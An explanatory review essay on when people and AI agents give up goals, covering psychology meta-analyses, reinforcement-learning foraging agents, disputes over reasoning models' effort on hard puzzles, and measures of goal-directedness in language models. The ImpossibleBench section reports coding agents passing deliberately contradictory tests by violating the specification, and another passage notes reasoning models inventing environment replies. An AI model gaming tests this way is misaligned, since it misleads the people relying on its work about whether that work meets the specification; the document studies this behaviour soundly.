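In *A meta-analytic review and conceptual model of the antecedents and outcomes of goal adjustment*, Riddell and colleagues (2025) combined 1,421 results from 235 studies and separated well-being from distress, which includes stress, anxiety and depression. An earlier meta-analysis of 7,241 people had found that well-being correlated at 0.08 with goal disengagement and 0.19 with reengagement. Another, of 28,145 people, found a correlation of 0.32 between well-being and a general readiness to adjust one's aims to circumstances.

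| Tendency | Correlation with well-being | Correlation with distress |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Letting go of goals | −0.03 (not significant) | −0.12 |
| Taking up new goals | 0.26 | −0.21 |
| General flexibility about goals | 0.33 | −0.27 |

People who let go of goals more easily were slightly less distressed, but they weren't happier. The correlation between letting go and distress was only −0.12. If both traits follow a bell curve, someone who is above average at letting go has about a 54% chance of being below average in distress, compared with 50% if there were no connection.

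About 36% of the studies were experiments or followed people over time, and in those the link between letting go and distress was the same size. But results varied widely between studies, and there were signs that journals had published positive findings more readily than negative ones. Riddell and colleagues rate the overall quality of the evidence as low to moderate.

The effect may also run in the other direction, since people who already feel well may find it easier to start something new. In two studies (Haase, 2021), well-being predicted later gains in people's ability to take up new goals, but not in their ability to let old ones go. At least part of the 0.26 in the table could therefore come from the effect of well-being on reengagement.

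### Giving up effort without giving up commitment

*Giving up on unattainable goals* (2007) states that successful goal disengagement requires withdrawing both effort and commitment. People often withdraw one without the other. Kappes and Schattke describe a survey from early in the COVID-19 pandemic in which more than a quarter of participants had stopped pursuing a goal or were unsure whether they would continue. Participants nevertheless said they still cared about their goals.

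Psychologists call a goal frozen if a person has stopped working towards it but remains attached to it. Hubley and Scholer found that people with a larger share of frozen goals reported more stress, depression and anxiety. Effort alone doesn't show whether someone is still attached to a goal, since people also keep working towards goals they no longer care about, as when someone stays in a job for the money.

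The standard questionnaire can't separate effort from commitment either. Wrosch and colleagues wrote separate items for each, but the two sets of answers correlated at 0.72. Given how inconsistently people answered the items within each set, we would expect a correlation of about 0.71 even if both sets measured the same thing. Wrosch and colleagues combined them into a single score, and Dickson and colleagues couldn't tell them apart in their own data. Most of the evidence on goal disengagement comes from this questionnaire, and therefore doesn't show whether people have stopped trying to reach a goal, stopped wanting it, or both.

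Experiments give better evidence. Mayer and Freund gave people two goals that competed for their time and made them put one aside, either temporarily or permanently. Both groups came to value that goal less, and the drop was larger when the loss was permanent. The experimenters then let the temporary group return to the goal. Those who returned had hardly lowered their opinion of it, while those who didn't had lowered it about as much as the people who had lost it permanently. Until then, those who returned and those who didn't had behaved in the same way. An observer can therefore tell them apart by removing the obstacle and seeing who returns.

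Effort can also be a poor guide to commitment while a person is still trying. According to motivation intensity theory, which Jack Brehm and Elizabeth Self developed in the 1980s, people put in as much effort as a task needs, as long as success is possible and worth it. The goal's importance determines only the maximum effort they are willing to make. Suppose two students know that an essay will take three hours, but one is willing to spend up to four hours on it and the other up to 20. Both will work for three hours. If the essay turns out to need 10 hours, the first should give up and the second should carry on. Kappes and Schattke note that many studies support the theory but some conflict with it.

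### The period of doubt before quitting

Before people give up an important goal, they often spend some time unable to decide whether to keep pursuing it or let it go. The psychologist Veronika Brandstätter and her colleagues call this conflict an action crisis. It usually follows repeated setbacks. The person moves back and forth between working out how to reach the goal and asking whether she should want it. Bratman thought that people with a settled intention normally don't need to ask the second question.

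In the review by Riddell and colleagues, action crises correlated at 0.36 with goal disengagement, across seven results and 3,128 people. Part of this correlation follows almost by definition, because someone who is thinking of quitting is already closer to quitting than someone who isn't.

Diary-style research gives a better idea of what sets off the doubts. Ghassemi and colleagues used experience sampling, in which people report repeatedly during their daily lives. People in an intense action crisis had doubts particularly after setbacks, and people in general had more doubts when they were progressing more slowly than usual or more slowly than others. This resembles a forager comparing its current rate of gain with its average, though the study measured doubts, not whether people gave up their goals. Good news about the goal reduced doubts. Kappes and Schattke suggest that occasional good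 news may prolong a crisis, much as an occasional find can keep a forager in a nearly empty patch.

Whether people give up a goal also depends on what else they could do. When Aspinwall and Richter gave people unsolvable anagrams, most of those with no other task kept working until time ran out. Among those who could switch to other tasks, people who were more optimistic or more confident of their own mastery left the impossible anagrams much sooner than others. Optimists may expect to gain more from the next task, so they would lose more by staying.

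As an action crisis goes on, people tend to see the goal as less attainable and less desirable, and the loss of desirability in particular is associated with improved well-being. An obstacle can make a goal less desirable. When Rühs and colleagues prevented people from pursuing a social goal, the participants felt worse and came to want the goal less, and those whose desire faded more recovered better from their bad mood. People who are asked about a goal only after quitting may therefore understate how much they wanted it while they were trying.

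People who decide to give up a goal sometimes go on to question that decision, which Holding, Moore and colleagues (2022) call an inaction crisis. In two studies that followed people over time, those who were letting go out of shame or under pressure had more of these doubts and made less progress in letting go. People who felt that the goal no longer reflected their values had fewer doubts and made more progress.

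### Whether low mood helps people let go

The sadness in Klinger's third phase may be useful. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse proposed in 2000 that low mood helps people withdraw from goals they can't reach. Someone who feels sad and tired puts less energy into a hopeless project and can eventually use that energy for something else. Research on emotion offers a possible mechanism. People who think they can overcome an obstacle tend to get angry and try harder, while those who think they can't tend to become sad, lose interest and value the goal less.

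*Depressive symptoms can be useful* (2009) tested Nesse's idea by following adolescent girls. If he is right, girls with more depressive symptoms at the start should become better at letting go of goals over the next year, and this should then reduce their symptoms. As the title indicates, the researchers concluded that their results supported the hypothesis. But in Haase's two studies, neither depressive symptoms nor negative feelings predicted later changes in people's ability to let go.

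Dickson and colleagues found that 42 people with depression reported finding it easier to let go of goals than 51 people who had never been depressed, scoring an average of 11.1 versus 8.9 on a scale from 4 to 20. The researchers had expected the depressed group to find it harder. The depressed group rated their goals as just as important as the other group did, but thought they were less likely to achieve them. This fits Morton and Paul's view that people often quit because they lose confidence, without caring any less.

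The same group scored lower on taking up new goals, at 17.4 on a scale from 6 to 30, compared with 21.6. So even if low mood helped these patients let go of old goals, it did not seem to help them move on to better ones. They may also have been giving up too early on goals they could have reached. People's reports of letting go may not match their behaviour, since the depressed participants in one of the waiting experiments described earlier held on too long.

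In the review by Riddell and colleagues, people who let go more easily were slightly less depressed, with a correlation of −0.14, which seems to contradict Dickson's result. Klinger's cycle could explain both findings. Someone who can't let go of a failing goal may become depressed because of it, the depression may then help her let go, and she may feel better afterwards. Depression would then be linked with holding on in surveys taken early in the cycle, but with letting go in later ones. Riddell and colleagues found no clear evidence that unpleasant feelings lead to goal disengagement, but their estimate of −0.10 was imprecise, with a margin of error from −0.29 to 0.09, so a small effect in either direction remains possible.

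Another objection is that depression can make people give up far more than hopeless goals. In *A reduced state of being* (2021), an interview study of young adults with depressive disorders in Singapore, one participant called her illness "a stop button in my life". She had stopped going to school and given up everything she liked doing. Nesse's proposal might still hold for ordinary low mood, just as pain can be useful even though chronic pain often isn't. To support it, researchers would need to show that low mood makes people quit unreachable goals more than reachable ones.

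### Whether quitting was the better choice

Comparing people who quit with people who carry on is misleading, because people tend to quit goals that are already failing. Suppose 200 people are trying to become professional musicians, and half would succeed if they kept going. Those who succeed will rate their lives 6 out of 10, those who keep trying and fail 3, and those who quit 5. If 80 of the people who would have failed quit, along with 20 of those who would have succeeded, the people who carry on will average 5.4 and the quitters 5, even though the quitters would have averaged only 3.6 if they had carried on.

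Quitting raised the life ratings of 80 of the quitters by 2 points and lowered those of the other 20 by 1 point, an average gain of 1.4. But the quitters still rate their lives at 5 on average, compared with 5.4 for those who carried on, which makes quitting look like a mistake. The same problem affects the finding by Riddell and colleagues that goal disengagement correlates at −0.13 with progress towards goals. Letting go of a goal slows progress, but people also let go because they are already progressing slowly.

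Following people over time shows which came first, but it doesn't fully solve this problem, because someone may quit after noticing signs of failure that the researcher never measured. Experiments that block a goal, as Rühs and colleagues did, remove the selection but also take away the person's decision to quit. The waiting experiments avoid both problems, because participants choose when to quit and the experimenter knows the best policy. With a career or a marriage, though, nobody knows what would have happened if the person had stayed. In Curtin University's announcement of the 2025 review, Riddell says the next step is to find out when people should persist and when they should change course, without giving up too early.

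## Experiments on AI agents: depleting patches and impossible tasks

A researcher can run the same AI agent on a task many times and change one thing between runs, which is impossible with a career or a marriage. If she trained the agent, she also knows what reward it learned to collect, whereas a biologist has to guess what a great tit is seeking.

### Foragers trained by trial and error

In reinforcement learning, a computer program tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and gradually adjusts itself to collect more. In *Adaptive patch foraging in deep reinforcement learning agents*, Wispinski, Butcher and colleagues (2022) used this method to train 12 agents to forage in a simulated world with two patches. An agent earned reward on every step it spent inside a patch, but the reward fell by about 1% a step. When the agent entered one patch, the other refilled. Each patch darkened as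 it ran down, so the agent could see how much reward was left.

The agents left a patch after about 122 steps on average and then travelled for about 58 steps without reward. They stayed almost 10 steps longer for every extra metre between patches, a response Cowie also found in great tits. Like many animals and people, they also stayed too long, by an average of 15.8 steps.

The method probably understates this error slightly. Wispinski and colleagues calculated each agent's optimal leaving time from the average rate that agent achieved. An agent that stays too long lowers its own average, which makes the calculated optimal time later. In the earlier example, a bird that always stays 20 minutes on a tree is 11.4 minutes late, but this method would count it as only 9.4 minutes late. The distortion is much smaller for smaller errors.

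Most of the over-staying came from the goal the researchers gave the agents. Reinforcement learning usually discounts rewards, so a reward counts for less the longer the agent has to wait for it. Leaving a patch means giving up a small reward now for a larger one after the journey, so an agent that discounts should stay longer. If the bird's food lost 5% of its value with each minute of delay, its best stay would rise from 8.6 minutes to 9.6, and at 20% a minute it would rise to 14.8.

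When Wispinski and colleagues allowed for the agents' discounting of later rewards, the average error fell to 0.9 steps. With only 12 agents, the true average could still be about six steps too late or five too early. The researchers also varied how much weight the agents were trained to give later rewards, which nobody can do with a real bird. As expected, agents that gave them more weight left closer to the optimal time under the marginal value theorem.

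The researchers also examined one agent's neural network. Activity in some units rose during each visit, and rose faster on visits that ended early. When the patches were further apart, the activity rose more before the agent left. Recordings from the brains of foraging monkeys show a similar pattern, but Wispinski and colleagues caution that this doesn't prove that the agents or the animals decide by accumulating evidence up to a threshold.

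### Whether a forager needs to predict

Fonseca, Ríos and colleagues (2025), in *World Models Unlock Optimal Foraging Strategies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, asked whether an agent forages better if it can predict what will happen next. They used a two-dimensional world with two patches, where the reward again fell by about 1% a step. The patches were 3, 5, 7 or 9 squares apart, and the agent could cross one square per step. The marginal value theorem gives best stays of about 24, 30, 35 and 40 steps for these distances.

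The researchers compared three learning algorithms, testing each trained agent 25 times on every map. DreamerV2 builds a world model, a compact internal simulation that predicts how the surroundings and the reward will change, and uses it to try out actions before taking them. PPO and R2D2 learn which actions earn reward without building such a model.

The DreamerV2 agent stayed for roughly the optimal time under the theorem, though it tended to stay too long on at least three of the four maps. PPO was far off, staying longest on the map where it should have stayed for the shortest time, so it would have scored highest on a measure of persistence where it was performing worst. R2D2 showed no sign of learning the task, and the researchers left it out of the tests.

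Discounting explains little of the DreamerV2 agent's over-staying, because at the discount rate the researchers used, it should lengthen the best stay by less than two steps on any map. Fonseca and colleagues suggest that the agent's limited view of its surroundings and the randomness in its choices also contributed.

Fonseca and colleagues conclude that the ability to anticipate, rather than reward maximization alone, produces efficient patch leaving. The evidence doesn't support so strong a claim, because Wispinski's agents had no world model and also came close to the best policy for their task. Wispinski's agents trained for 120 million steps, though, compared with 1.5 million for Fonseca's, and Fonseca and colleagues didn't tune any of their three algorithms. A safer conclusion is that a world model reduces the experience an agent needs to learn when to leave. This fits the simulations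 by Kilpatrick and El Hady, in which inference also did better than trial and error.

### Language models that search and choose

A language model learns mainly by predicting text, so nobody has specified its goal as precisely as Wispinski did for his agents. Researchers usually give it a goal in words and watch what it does.

*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) put language models in a simulated landscape where they had to find energy. The models made more long moves than an agent moving at random, and the researchers compared their movements to those of animals that search closely where food is plentiful and travel further where it isn't. With the same landscape and task, the models gathered two to three times as much energy when they received their surroundings as a list of coordinates instead of a map drawn in text characters. An observer who saw only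 the map version could therefore have mistaken trouble reading the map for a lack of interest in the energy.

*Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) tested language models and people on bandit tasks, in which a player repeatedly chooses between options with unknown reward rates. People were more likely than the models to repeat their previous choice. In a task with four options, the models explored more than people at the start and less towards the end. Models that wrote out their reasoning first explored more deliberately and lost less reward to bad choices. A bandit task resembles patch leaving because the player has to decide whether to stay with an option, but switching takes no travel time, so the task tests only part of the decision.

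### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

Many newer language models, called reasoning models, write out their reasoning at length before they answer. The number of tokens (word fragments) in this reasoning is a natural measure of how long a model stays with a problem.

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, measured it on four puzzles that they could make gradually harder. In the Tower of Hanoi, for example, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. Each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves needed. The researchers tested models including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, with 25 attempts at each level of difficulty.

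Beyond a certain difficulty, every model's accuracy fell almost to zero. The models used more tokens as the puzzles got harder until about that point, then began to use fewer, although they had plenty left. The drop in token use was largest for o3-mini and smaller for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Shojaee and colleagues called this drop counterintuitive and took it as a sign of a fundamental limit on how these models reason.

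Motivation intensity theory predicts a similar rise and fall in human effort, which makes the result less surprising. But a person who stops can do something else with the time, whereas these models had only one puzzle and gained nothing by saving tokens. They were like the bird on its last tree before dark, which should keep feeding. Training might have taught the models to keep hopeless answers short, but the experiment didn't test this.

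Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the failures came mainly from the design of the experiment. One of his two main criticisms was that some versions of the River Crossing puzzle had no solution. In the puzzle, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. With a boat for three people, six or more pairs can't all get across. The researchers had nevertheless counted every attempt at these versions as a failure, so a model that correctly said the puzzle was impossible would have scored the same as one that made an illegal move.

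The second criticism was that long Tower of Hanoi solutions would exceed the output limit, which was 64,000 tokens for most of the models. The table uses Lawsen's estimate of 10 tokens per move.

| Disks | Fewest moves | Tokens needed to list them | Share of a 64,000-token limit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 0.5% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 4% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 16% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 64% |
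| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | 512% |

This rules out 15 disks, but most of the models were already failing with fewer than nine. Lawsen acknowledged this and suggested that models stop early because they predict that the answer will be too long. He cited a replication in which a model wrote that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". When he asked several models for a short program to print the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always got it right, though he ran too few trials for a firm result.

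The Decoder later reported that Lawsen had meant his comment as a joke, that Claude 4 Opus had written it, and that it contained many mistakes. The point about River Crossing still holds, because it follows from the rules of the puzzle.

Shojaee and colleagues revised their paper, removing River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They also pointed out that models mostly failed River Crossing from three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. In Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, a model's first wrong move typically came after about 40 of the 255 moves. A decision to stop early to save space can't explain these failures, because it would leave the list of moves unfinished, and these models were making illegal moves.

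However, the researchers analysed only answers that listed moves in the format they had asked for. This may have excluded some answers in which a model openly declined to continue, so their data are a poor guide to how often models chose to stop.

### What the replications found

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used only River Crossing puzzles that had solutions, and the model reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. It did worst and used the most tokens on puzzles with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work.

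Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked the model for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from where the last had ended. The model still had trouble at around eight disks, and it still used fewer tokens per request on puzzles that were too hard for it. Each answer was short, so the length of the full solution should not have caused this drop. They suggest that the model implicitly recognised that the task was beyond it.

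The researchers then had two copies of the model take turns solving the puzzle. The pair began to struggle at only four disks, but they kept using large numbers of tokens whether or not they were making progress. In most trials they made no illegal moves but went back and forth between the same positions without finishing. The same model therefore cut its effort in one arrangement and carried on indefinitely in the other, where it solved fewer puzzles.

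Other work supports a simpler explanation for the drop in accuracy, which is that small random errors add up over a long solution. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) gave models 30,000 tokens for the Tower of Hanoi and found that they never ran out, so output limits weren't the main problem. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) found the same collapse on a version with shuffled disk labels and attributed it to accumulated random errors. If a model gets each move wrong 0.5% of the time, however long the puzzle, it will complete 31 moves without a mistake in 86% of attempts, 255 moves in 28%, and 1,023 moves in fewer than 1%. Accumulated errors don't explain why the models used fewer tokens on harder puzzles.

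*A knockout blow for LLMs*, in Communications of the ACM, treated the original result as a serious setback for language models but conceded that many people also make mistakes with eight disks. Few would conclude from these mistakes that those people didn't want to solve the puzzle.

### How newer models spend their effort

Later models don't always cut their effort on harder problems. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.2 on problems that require combining information from the whole input. The model's token use grew in proportion to the size of the problem, and it got nearly all the answers right. On some easier kinds of problem, its token use didn't grow with size. Judged by token use, the model would seem persistent on the first set of problems but not on the second, although it was doing roughly what each required.

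*OckBench* (2025) compared nine settings of OpenAI's reasoning models and found that they generally used more tokens on problems that models seldom solved. On the hardest problems, token use varied widely but was often still large, and the extra tokens usually didn't produce a correct answer. The smaller of two Qwen3.5 models persisted much longer than the larger but was less accurate, averaging about 116,000 tokens per problem and getting 21.5% right, while the larger averaged about 26,000 and got 67.5% right.

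The collapse in accuracy also occurs in newer models. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 on problems that need long chains of reasoning. Without tools, accuracy on the deeper problems was about 1%. When the models could write and run code, it was at least 88% in a comparable test. This fits Lawsen's finding that models could write a program for a puzzle that they couldn't solve move by move. A model that stops working step by step and writes a program has given up a method but kept the goal, like James's frog under the jar.

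### When stopping is the right answer

The River Crossing puzzles were unsolvable by accident, but some researchers make tasks impossible on purpose. For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took programming tasks from the benchmarks LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench. Each task has a written specification and tests that check the finished program. The researchers changed the tests to contradict the specification, and told the models to follow the specification. No program that followed it could then pass, so the right response was to stop and report the conflict.

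An agent can pass an impossible task only by violating the specification, so the best possible score is 0%. An agent that abandoned every task would also score 0%, so the score is informative only alongside results on the original tasks. Zhong and colleagues therefore report both.

In the main experiment, the agents had a fixed number of turns and were told whenever a submission had failed. On the SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 passed 54% of the time and o3 passed 49%. The researchers then let agents that found an error in a task end their attempt immediately by submitting a phrase asking for a human to step in. GPT-5's pass rate fell to 9% and o3's to 12%, with only a small loss of performance on the original tasks. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller.

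GPT-5's behaviour without the exit looks like determination to pass the tests by any means, but the same model usually stopped behaving this way on the same tasks when it had the exit. Part of the change may have come from the new instructions, since telling an agent how to report a faulty task also tells it that some tasks may be faulty. Either way, the result without the exit was a poor guide to what the model would do when it had an approved way to stop.

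Changing the instructions made a large difference even without the formal exit. Zhong and colleagues compared several sets of instructions on the LiveCodeBench tasks with contradictory tests. When the instructions only asked for a program that met the specification, GPT-5 and o3 both passed more than 85% of the time. A stricter version told the models to examine the tests critically, and to stop and explain if they found one that was wrong. GPT-5 then passed only 1% of the time and o3 33%. The change in instructions had no statistically significant effect on the models' performance on the original tasks.

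Instructions had less effect on the more complex SWE-bench tasks, where looser wording raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%. The same sentence can therefore change a model's willingness to stop much more on one kind of task than on another, so a measurement of an agent's persistence is hard to interpret without the exact instructions it received.

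## Tests of goal-directedness in language models

A language model that does badly on a task may lack the ability, or it may have the ability and not use it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as a model's "propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal", and calculate it as

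(actual return − random return) / (full-capability return − random return)

The return is the model's score on the task. The random return is what the model would get by choosing actions at random, and the full-capability return is what it would get by making full use of its abilities. A model that does its best has a goal-directedness score of 1, even if its best isn't very good. A model that performs at chance gets 0, and one that does worse than chance gets a negative score. A goal-directedness score above 1 means the researchers have underestimated the model's abilities.

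Suppose a model has to pick the taller of two blocks, one 7 cm high and the other 8 cm, and its return is the height of the block it picks. It can measure the blocks, but each reading is typically wrong by about 10%. Picking at random would return 7.5 cm on average. When the model's only job is to find a block's height, it averages four readings. That accuracy would let it pick the taller block 97% of the time, for an average return of 7.97 cm. In the actual task, it measures each block only once, picks correctly 83% of the time and gets an average of 7.83 cm. Its goal-directedness is its actual gain over random picking divided by the gain it was capable of, which is 0.33/0.47, or about 0.7. A model that could never do better than 83% would get the same 7.83 cm but score 1.

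### How subtasks estimate ability

Everitt and colleagues put language models in a simulated world of blocks between 5 and 10 cm high. A model could measure a block any number of times, and each reading had a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's true height. The researchers set four tasks and separately tested the abilities that each task requires.

| Task | What the model has to do | Abilities tested separately |
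| --- | --- | --- |
| Information Gathering | Measure the blocks and build the tallest possible tower from two of them | Estimating a height |
| Cognitive Effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers, with the lower one as high as possible | Listing the arrangements, calculating their heights, choosing the best |
| Plan and Execute | Solve the same problem and build the towers | The same three, plus building a given arrangement |
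| Combined | Solve the same problem and build the towers, starting with unknown heights | All five |

In Plan and Execute, the environment replaced 20% of the model's actions with random ones and added an irrelevant Wikipedia extract to 20% of its own replies.

To estimate the full-capability return in the Information Gathering task, the researchers recorded each model's errors when it only had to estimate a block's height. A simulation added one of these errors to the true height of each block in a set, then built a tower from the two blocks that looked tallest. The average over 10,000 simulations is the return the model should get if it measures as carefully in the larger task as in the subtask.

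The researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, ranging from GPT-3.5 Turbo to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They ran each model with 30 random seeds on every task and subtask, using three, four and five blocks. They left out runs that a model didn't finish in a reasonable number of steps, usually about 100. They also tried reasoning models, but these often invented the environment's replies, which made them hard to test.

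### What the models did

Most of the models were not fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and the results were too uncertain to rule out that these two were fully goal-directed.

Every model took significantly fewer readings per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run of the Combined task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once and wrote that it should probably take more measurements. It took no more, and the towers it built weren't the best possible.

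The goal-directedness scores also differed from plain performance. No model did Plan and Execute perfectly, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high because they built towers as well in the full task as in the subtask. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored lower because they were almost perfect at building a given arrangement but did no better than the other models on the full task.

Models often get worse as a conversation grows longer, which could produce the same pattern. To check, Everitt and colleagues took the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time within a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, so length alone can't explain the shortfall. The logs also show that the models nearly always understood the right approach, although three of the tasks needed a hint that the first arrangement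 a model thought of might not be the best.

The ranking of the models stayed roughly the same across the four tasks. Everitt and colleagues take this as a sign that goal-directedness is a fairly stable property of a model. But all four tasks involve stacking blocks, and they say establishing the measure would ideally take hundreds of tasks in dozens of domains.

Everitt and colleagues also tried to change a model's motivation through its instructions. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its performance on Information Gathering, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made it worse, especially with five blocks. Even with the encouragement, it performed far below what its measuring ability should have allowed. They report this comparison for only one model and one task.

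These results describe models from spring 2025, and models' abilities have changed a great deal since then. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025) reports that Gemini 3.1 Pro outperforms the best specialised planning programs on standard planning problems. A model can improve that much without using a larger share of its ability, so the result doesn't show how newer models would score on goal-directedness. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, among others, but let them choose their own goals, so it didn't measure how fully a model pursues a goal that someone else has given it. Most models either kept using a single solution or performed surprisingly poorly, whereas people explored gradually.

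### When to stop measuring

Everitt and colleagues also use the number of readings a model takes in the height subtask as a separate measure of goal-directedness. They compare this measure to tests in which people can stop at any time and are rewarded less and less for continuing. Deciding when to stop measuring is an optimal stopping problem, like deciding when to leave a patch. For a block 7.5 cm high, a single reading has a typical error of 0.75 cm, and the error of the average falls with the square root of the number of readings.

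| Readings | Typical error of the average (cm) | Improvement from the last reading (cm) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.75 | – |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.24 | 0.01 |

The right time to stop depends on the penalty for each reading. If the penalty is equivalent to an extra 0.15 cm of error, the model should stop after two readings. At 0.05 cm it should stop after four, and at 0.01 cm after 11. With no penalty, it should never stop. The prompt sets no penalty and explicitly allows any number of readings, so a model that optimized only for accuracy would keep measuring until something cut it off.

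A penalty for each reading could also explain why models measure less in a larger task. Suppose the model that has to choose between a 7 cm block and an 8 cm block subtracts 0.05 cm for every reading, from accuracy when it estimates a height and from height when it chooses a block. If it only has to estimate a height, it should take four readings. If it has to choose a block, one reading of each gives it an average height of 7.83 cm. A second reading of both would add only 0.08 cm, which is less than the 0.10 cm penalty. It should therefore measure each block once if it has to decide in advance how many readings to take. Its score of 0.7 would then come from the penalty, even though it gives a centimetre the same weight in both tasks.

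A model that looks at its readings as it goes can save effort by measuring again only where the choice is in doubt. For example, in one published run of Information Gathering with four blocks, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, took three more readings of the two that seemed tallest, and built the tallest possible tower.

Everitt and colleagues consider whether fewer readings were enough. They reply that taking fewer might have been justified if the models had still arranged the blocks in the best way, but most didn't. Their failure shows that the missing readings would have been useful, but not that they would have been worth the effort. When information takes effort to gather, an agent should accept some mistakes, just as a woodpecker using the best rule abandons some logs that contain food.

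Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have trained models to keep their answers short and finish tasks promptly, which could conflict directly with the goal of stacking blocks precisely. They compare this conflict to how people and animals trade off an explicit goal against background goals such as saving energy. In their view, it doesn't reduce the value of measuring how motivated a model is to pursue the goal in its prompt.

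That defence is reasonable for someone who wants to know how much work a model will do on request. A low score then means that the model used less than its full ability on the stated goal, for whatever reason. It doesn't show that the model was only weakly directed at the goal, because a strongly directed model that has learned to be brief could get the same score.

### Rebuilding a fallen tower

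Everitt and colleagues also measured persistence after a setback. They asked models to stack 15 blocks into one tower, which fell when it reached a preset height. They then told the model that strong winds had caused the fall and were making construction very difficult, and let it stop or start again. Except for the Gemini models, models that scored higher on the main measure also tended to build higher towers in this test.

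Two published runs show why quitting this task is hard to interpret. In September 2024, an earlier model, GPT-4-1106-preview, lost its tower at five blocks, reasoned that the wind might make a tower unfeasible, and stopped. Gemini 1.5 Pro lost its tower at 11 blocks, started again and stacked all 15.

The two models had different evidence about the wind. The first tower fell on the fourth stacking move, which suggests a risk of about one in four per move. At that rate, the chance of completing the 14 moves needed for a full tower is about 2%. The second tower fell on the tenth move, which suggests a risk of one in ten and a 23% chance of success. A model that believed what it read about the wind had a much better reason to try again after a fall on the tenth move than after one on the fourth. If trying again had no downside, even a 2% chance would be worth taking, so whether to stop depends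 on the downside of another attempt, which the prompt left out.

### A model that saves effort everywhere

The main measure can also make a model look more goal-directed than it is. Suppose a model could take several readings of each block but takes only one, both in the subtask and in the full task. The researchers will conclude from the subtask that it can't measure any better. In the example with two blocks, they will estimate its full-capability return at 7.83 cm, which is the return it actually gets, so it will score 1.

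A more diligent model might take 100 readings when it only has to estimate a block's height, but only four of each block when it has to choose the taller one. It chooses correctly 97% of the time, but with 100 readings it would almost never be wrong, so its score is 0.47/0.50, or 0.94. It does more work than the lazy model in both tasks and chooses correctly more often, yet it scores lower.

Everitt and colleagues assume that a small subtask requires less goal-directedness than a long task. They think their results support this, because otherwise the models would either have been fully goal-directed or have done worse only because of the longer conversation. But the results show only that many models hold back more effort in long tasks than in short ones, not that any model makes a full effort in short ones.

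The number of readings in the height subtask provides a partial check on whether laziness in the subtasks produced the high scores, because a lazy model would take few readings. Models that took more readings also tended to score higher on the main measure, with Gemini 1.5 Flash as an exception, which makes laziness a less likely explanation. However, some of the weaker models got stuck repeating the same action, so they could take many readings without trying to be accurate. Everitt and colleagues used the median number of readings to reduce this effect.

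### Measuring how well a goal predicts behaviour

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, take a different approach, based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it does. Their measure compares two predictions of an agent's choices. One assumes that the agent pursues a particular goal with some degree of competence and is otherwise as random as possible. The other assumes that it chooses entirely at random. The agent's score is

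(average log-probability of its choices under the goal) − (average log-probability under random choice)

The researchers use whatever degree of competence fits the agent best. They illustrate the measure with a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best prediction gives that choice a probability of 0.8. The average log-probability is then 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2, or −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random choice. The mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went towards the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible score for a choice between two options.

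This measure doesn't account for ability, which is Everitt and colleagues' main objection to earlier approaches. If the mouse does its best but goes the right way only 80% of the time because it has a poor sense of smell, it scores 0.19, whereas it would score 1 on the capability-conditioned measure.

The score also doesn't depend on how much the agent values its goal. MacDermott and colleagues prove that doubling the value of the cheese doesn't change the score, much as the best time for the bird to stay in a patch doesn't change in the marginal value theorem when all food becomes twice as valuable. They see this as an advantage because the scale of a utility function (a numerical measure of how good each outcome is for the agent) is usually arbitrary. But it means the score measures how well a goal predicts an agent's behaviour, not how strongly the agent wants something. A mouse that always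 avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because its behaviour is just as predictable from the cheese. The researchers mention that a minus sign could mark such cases.

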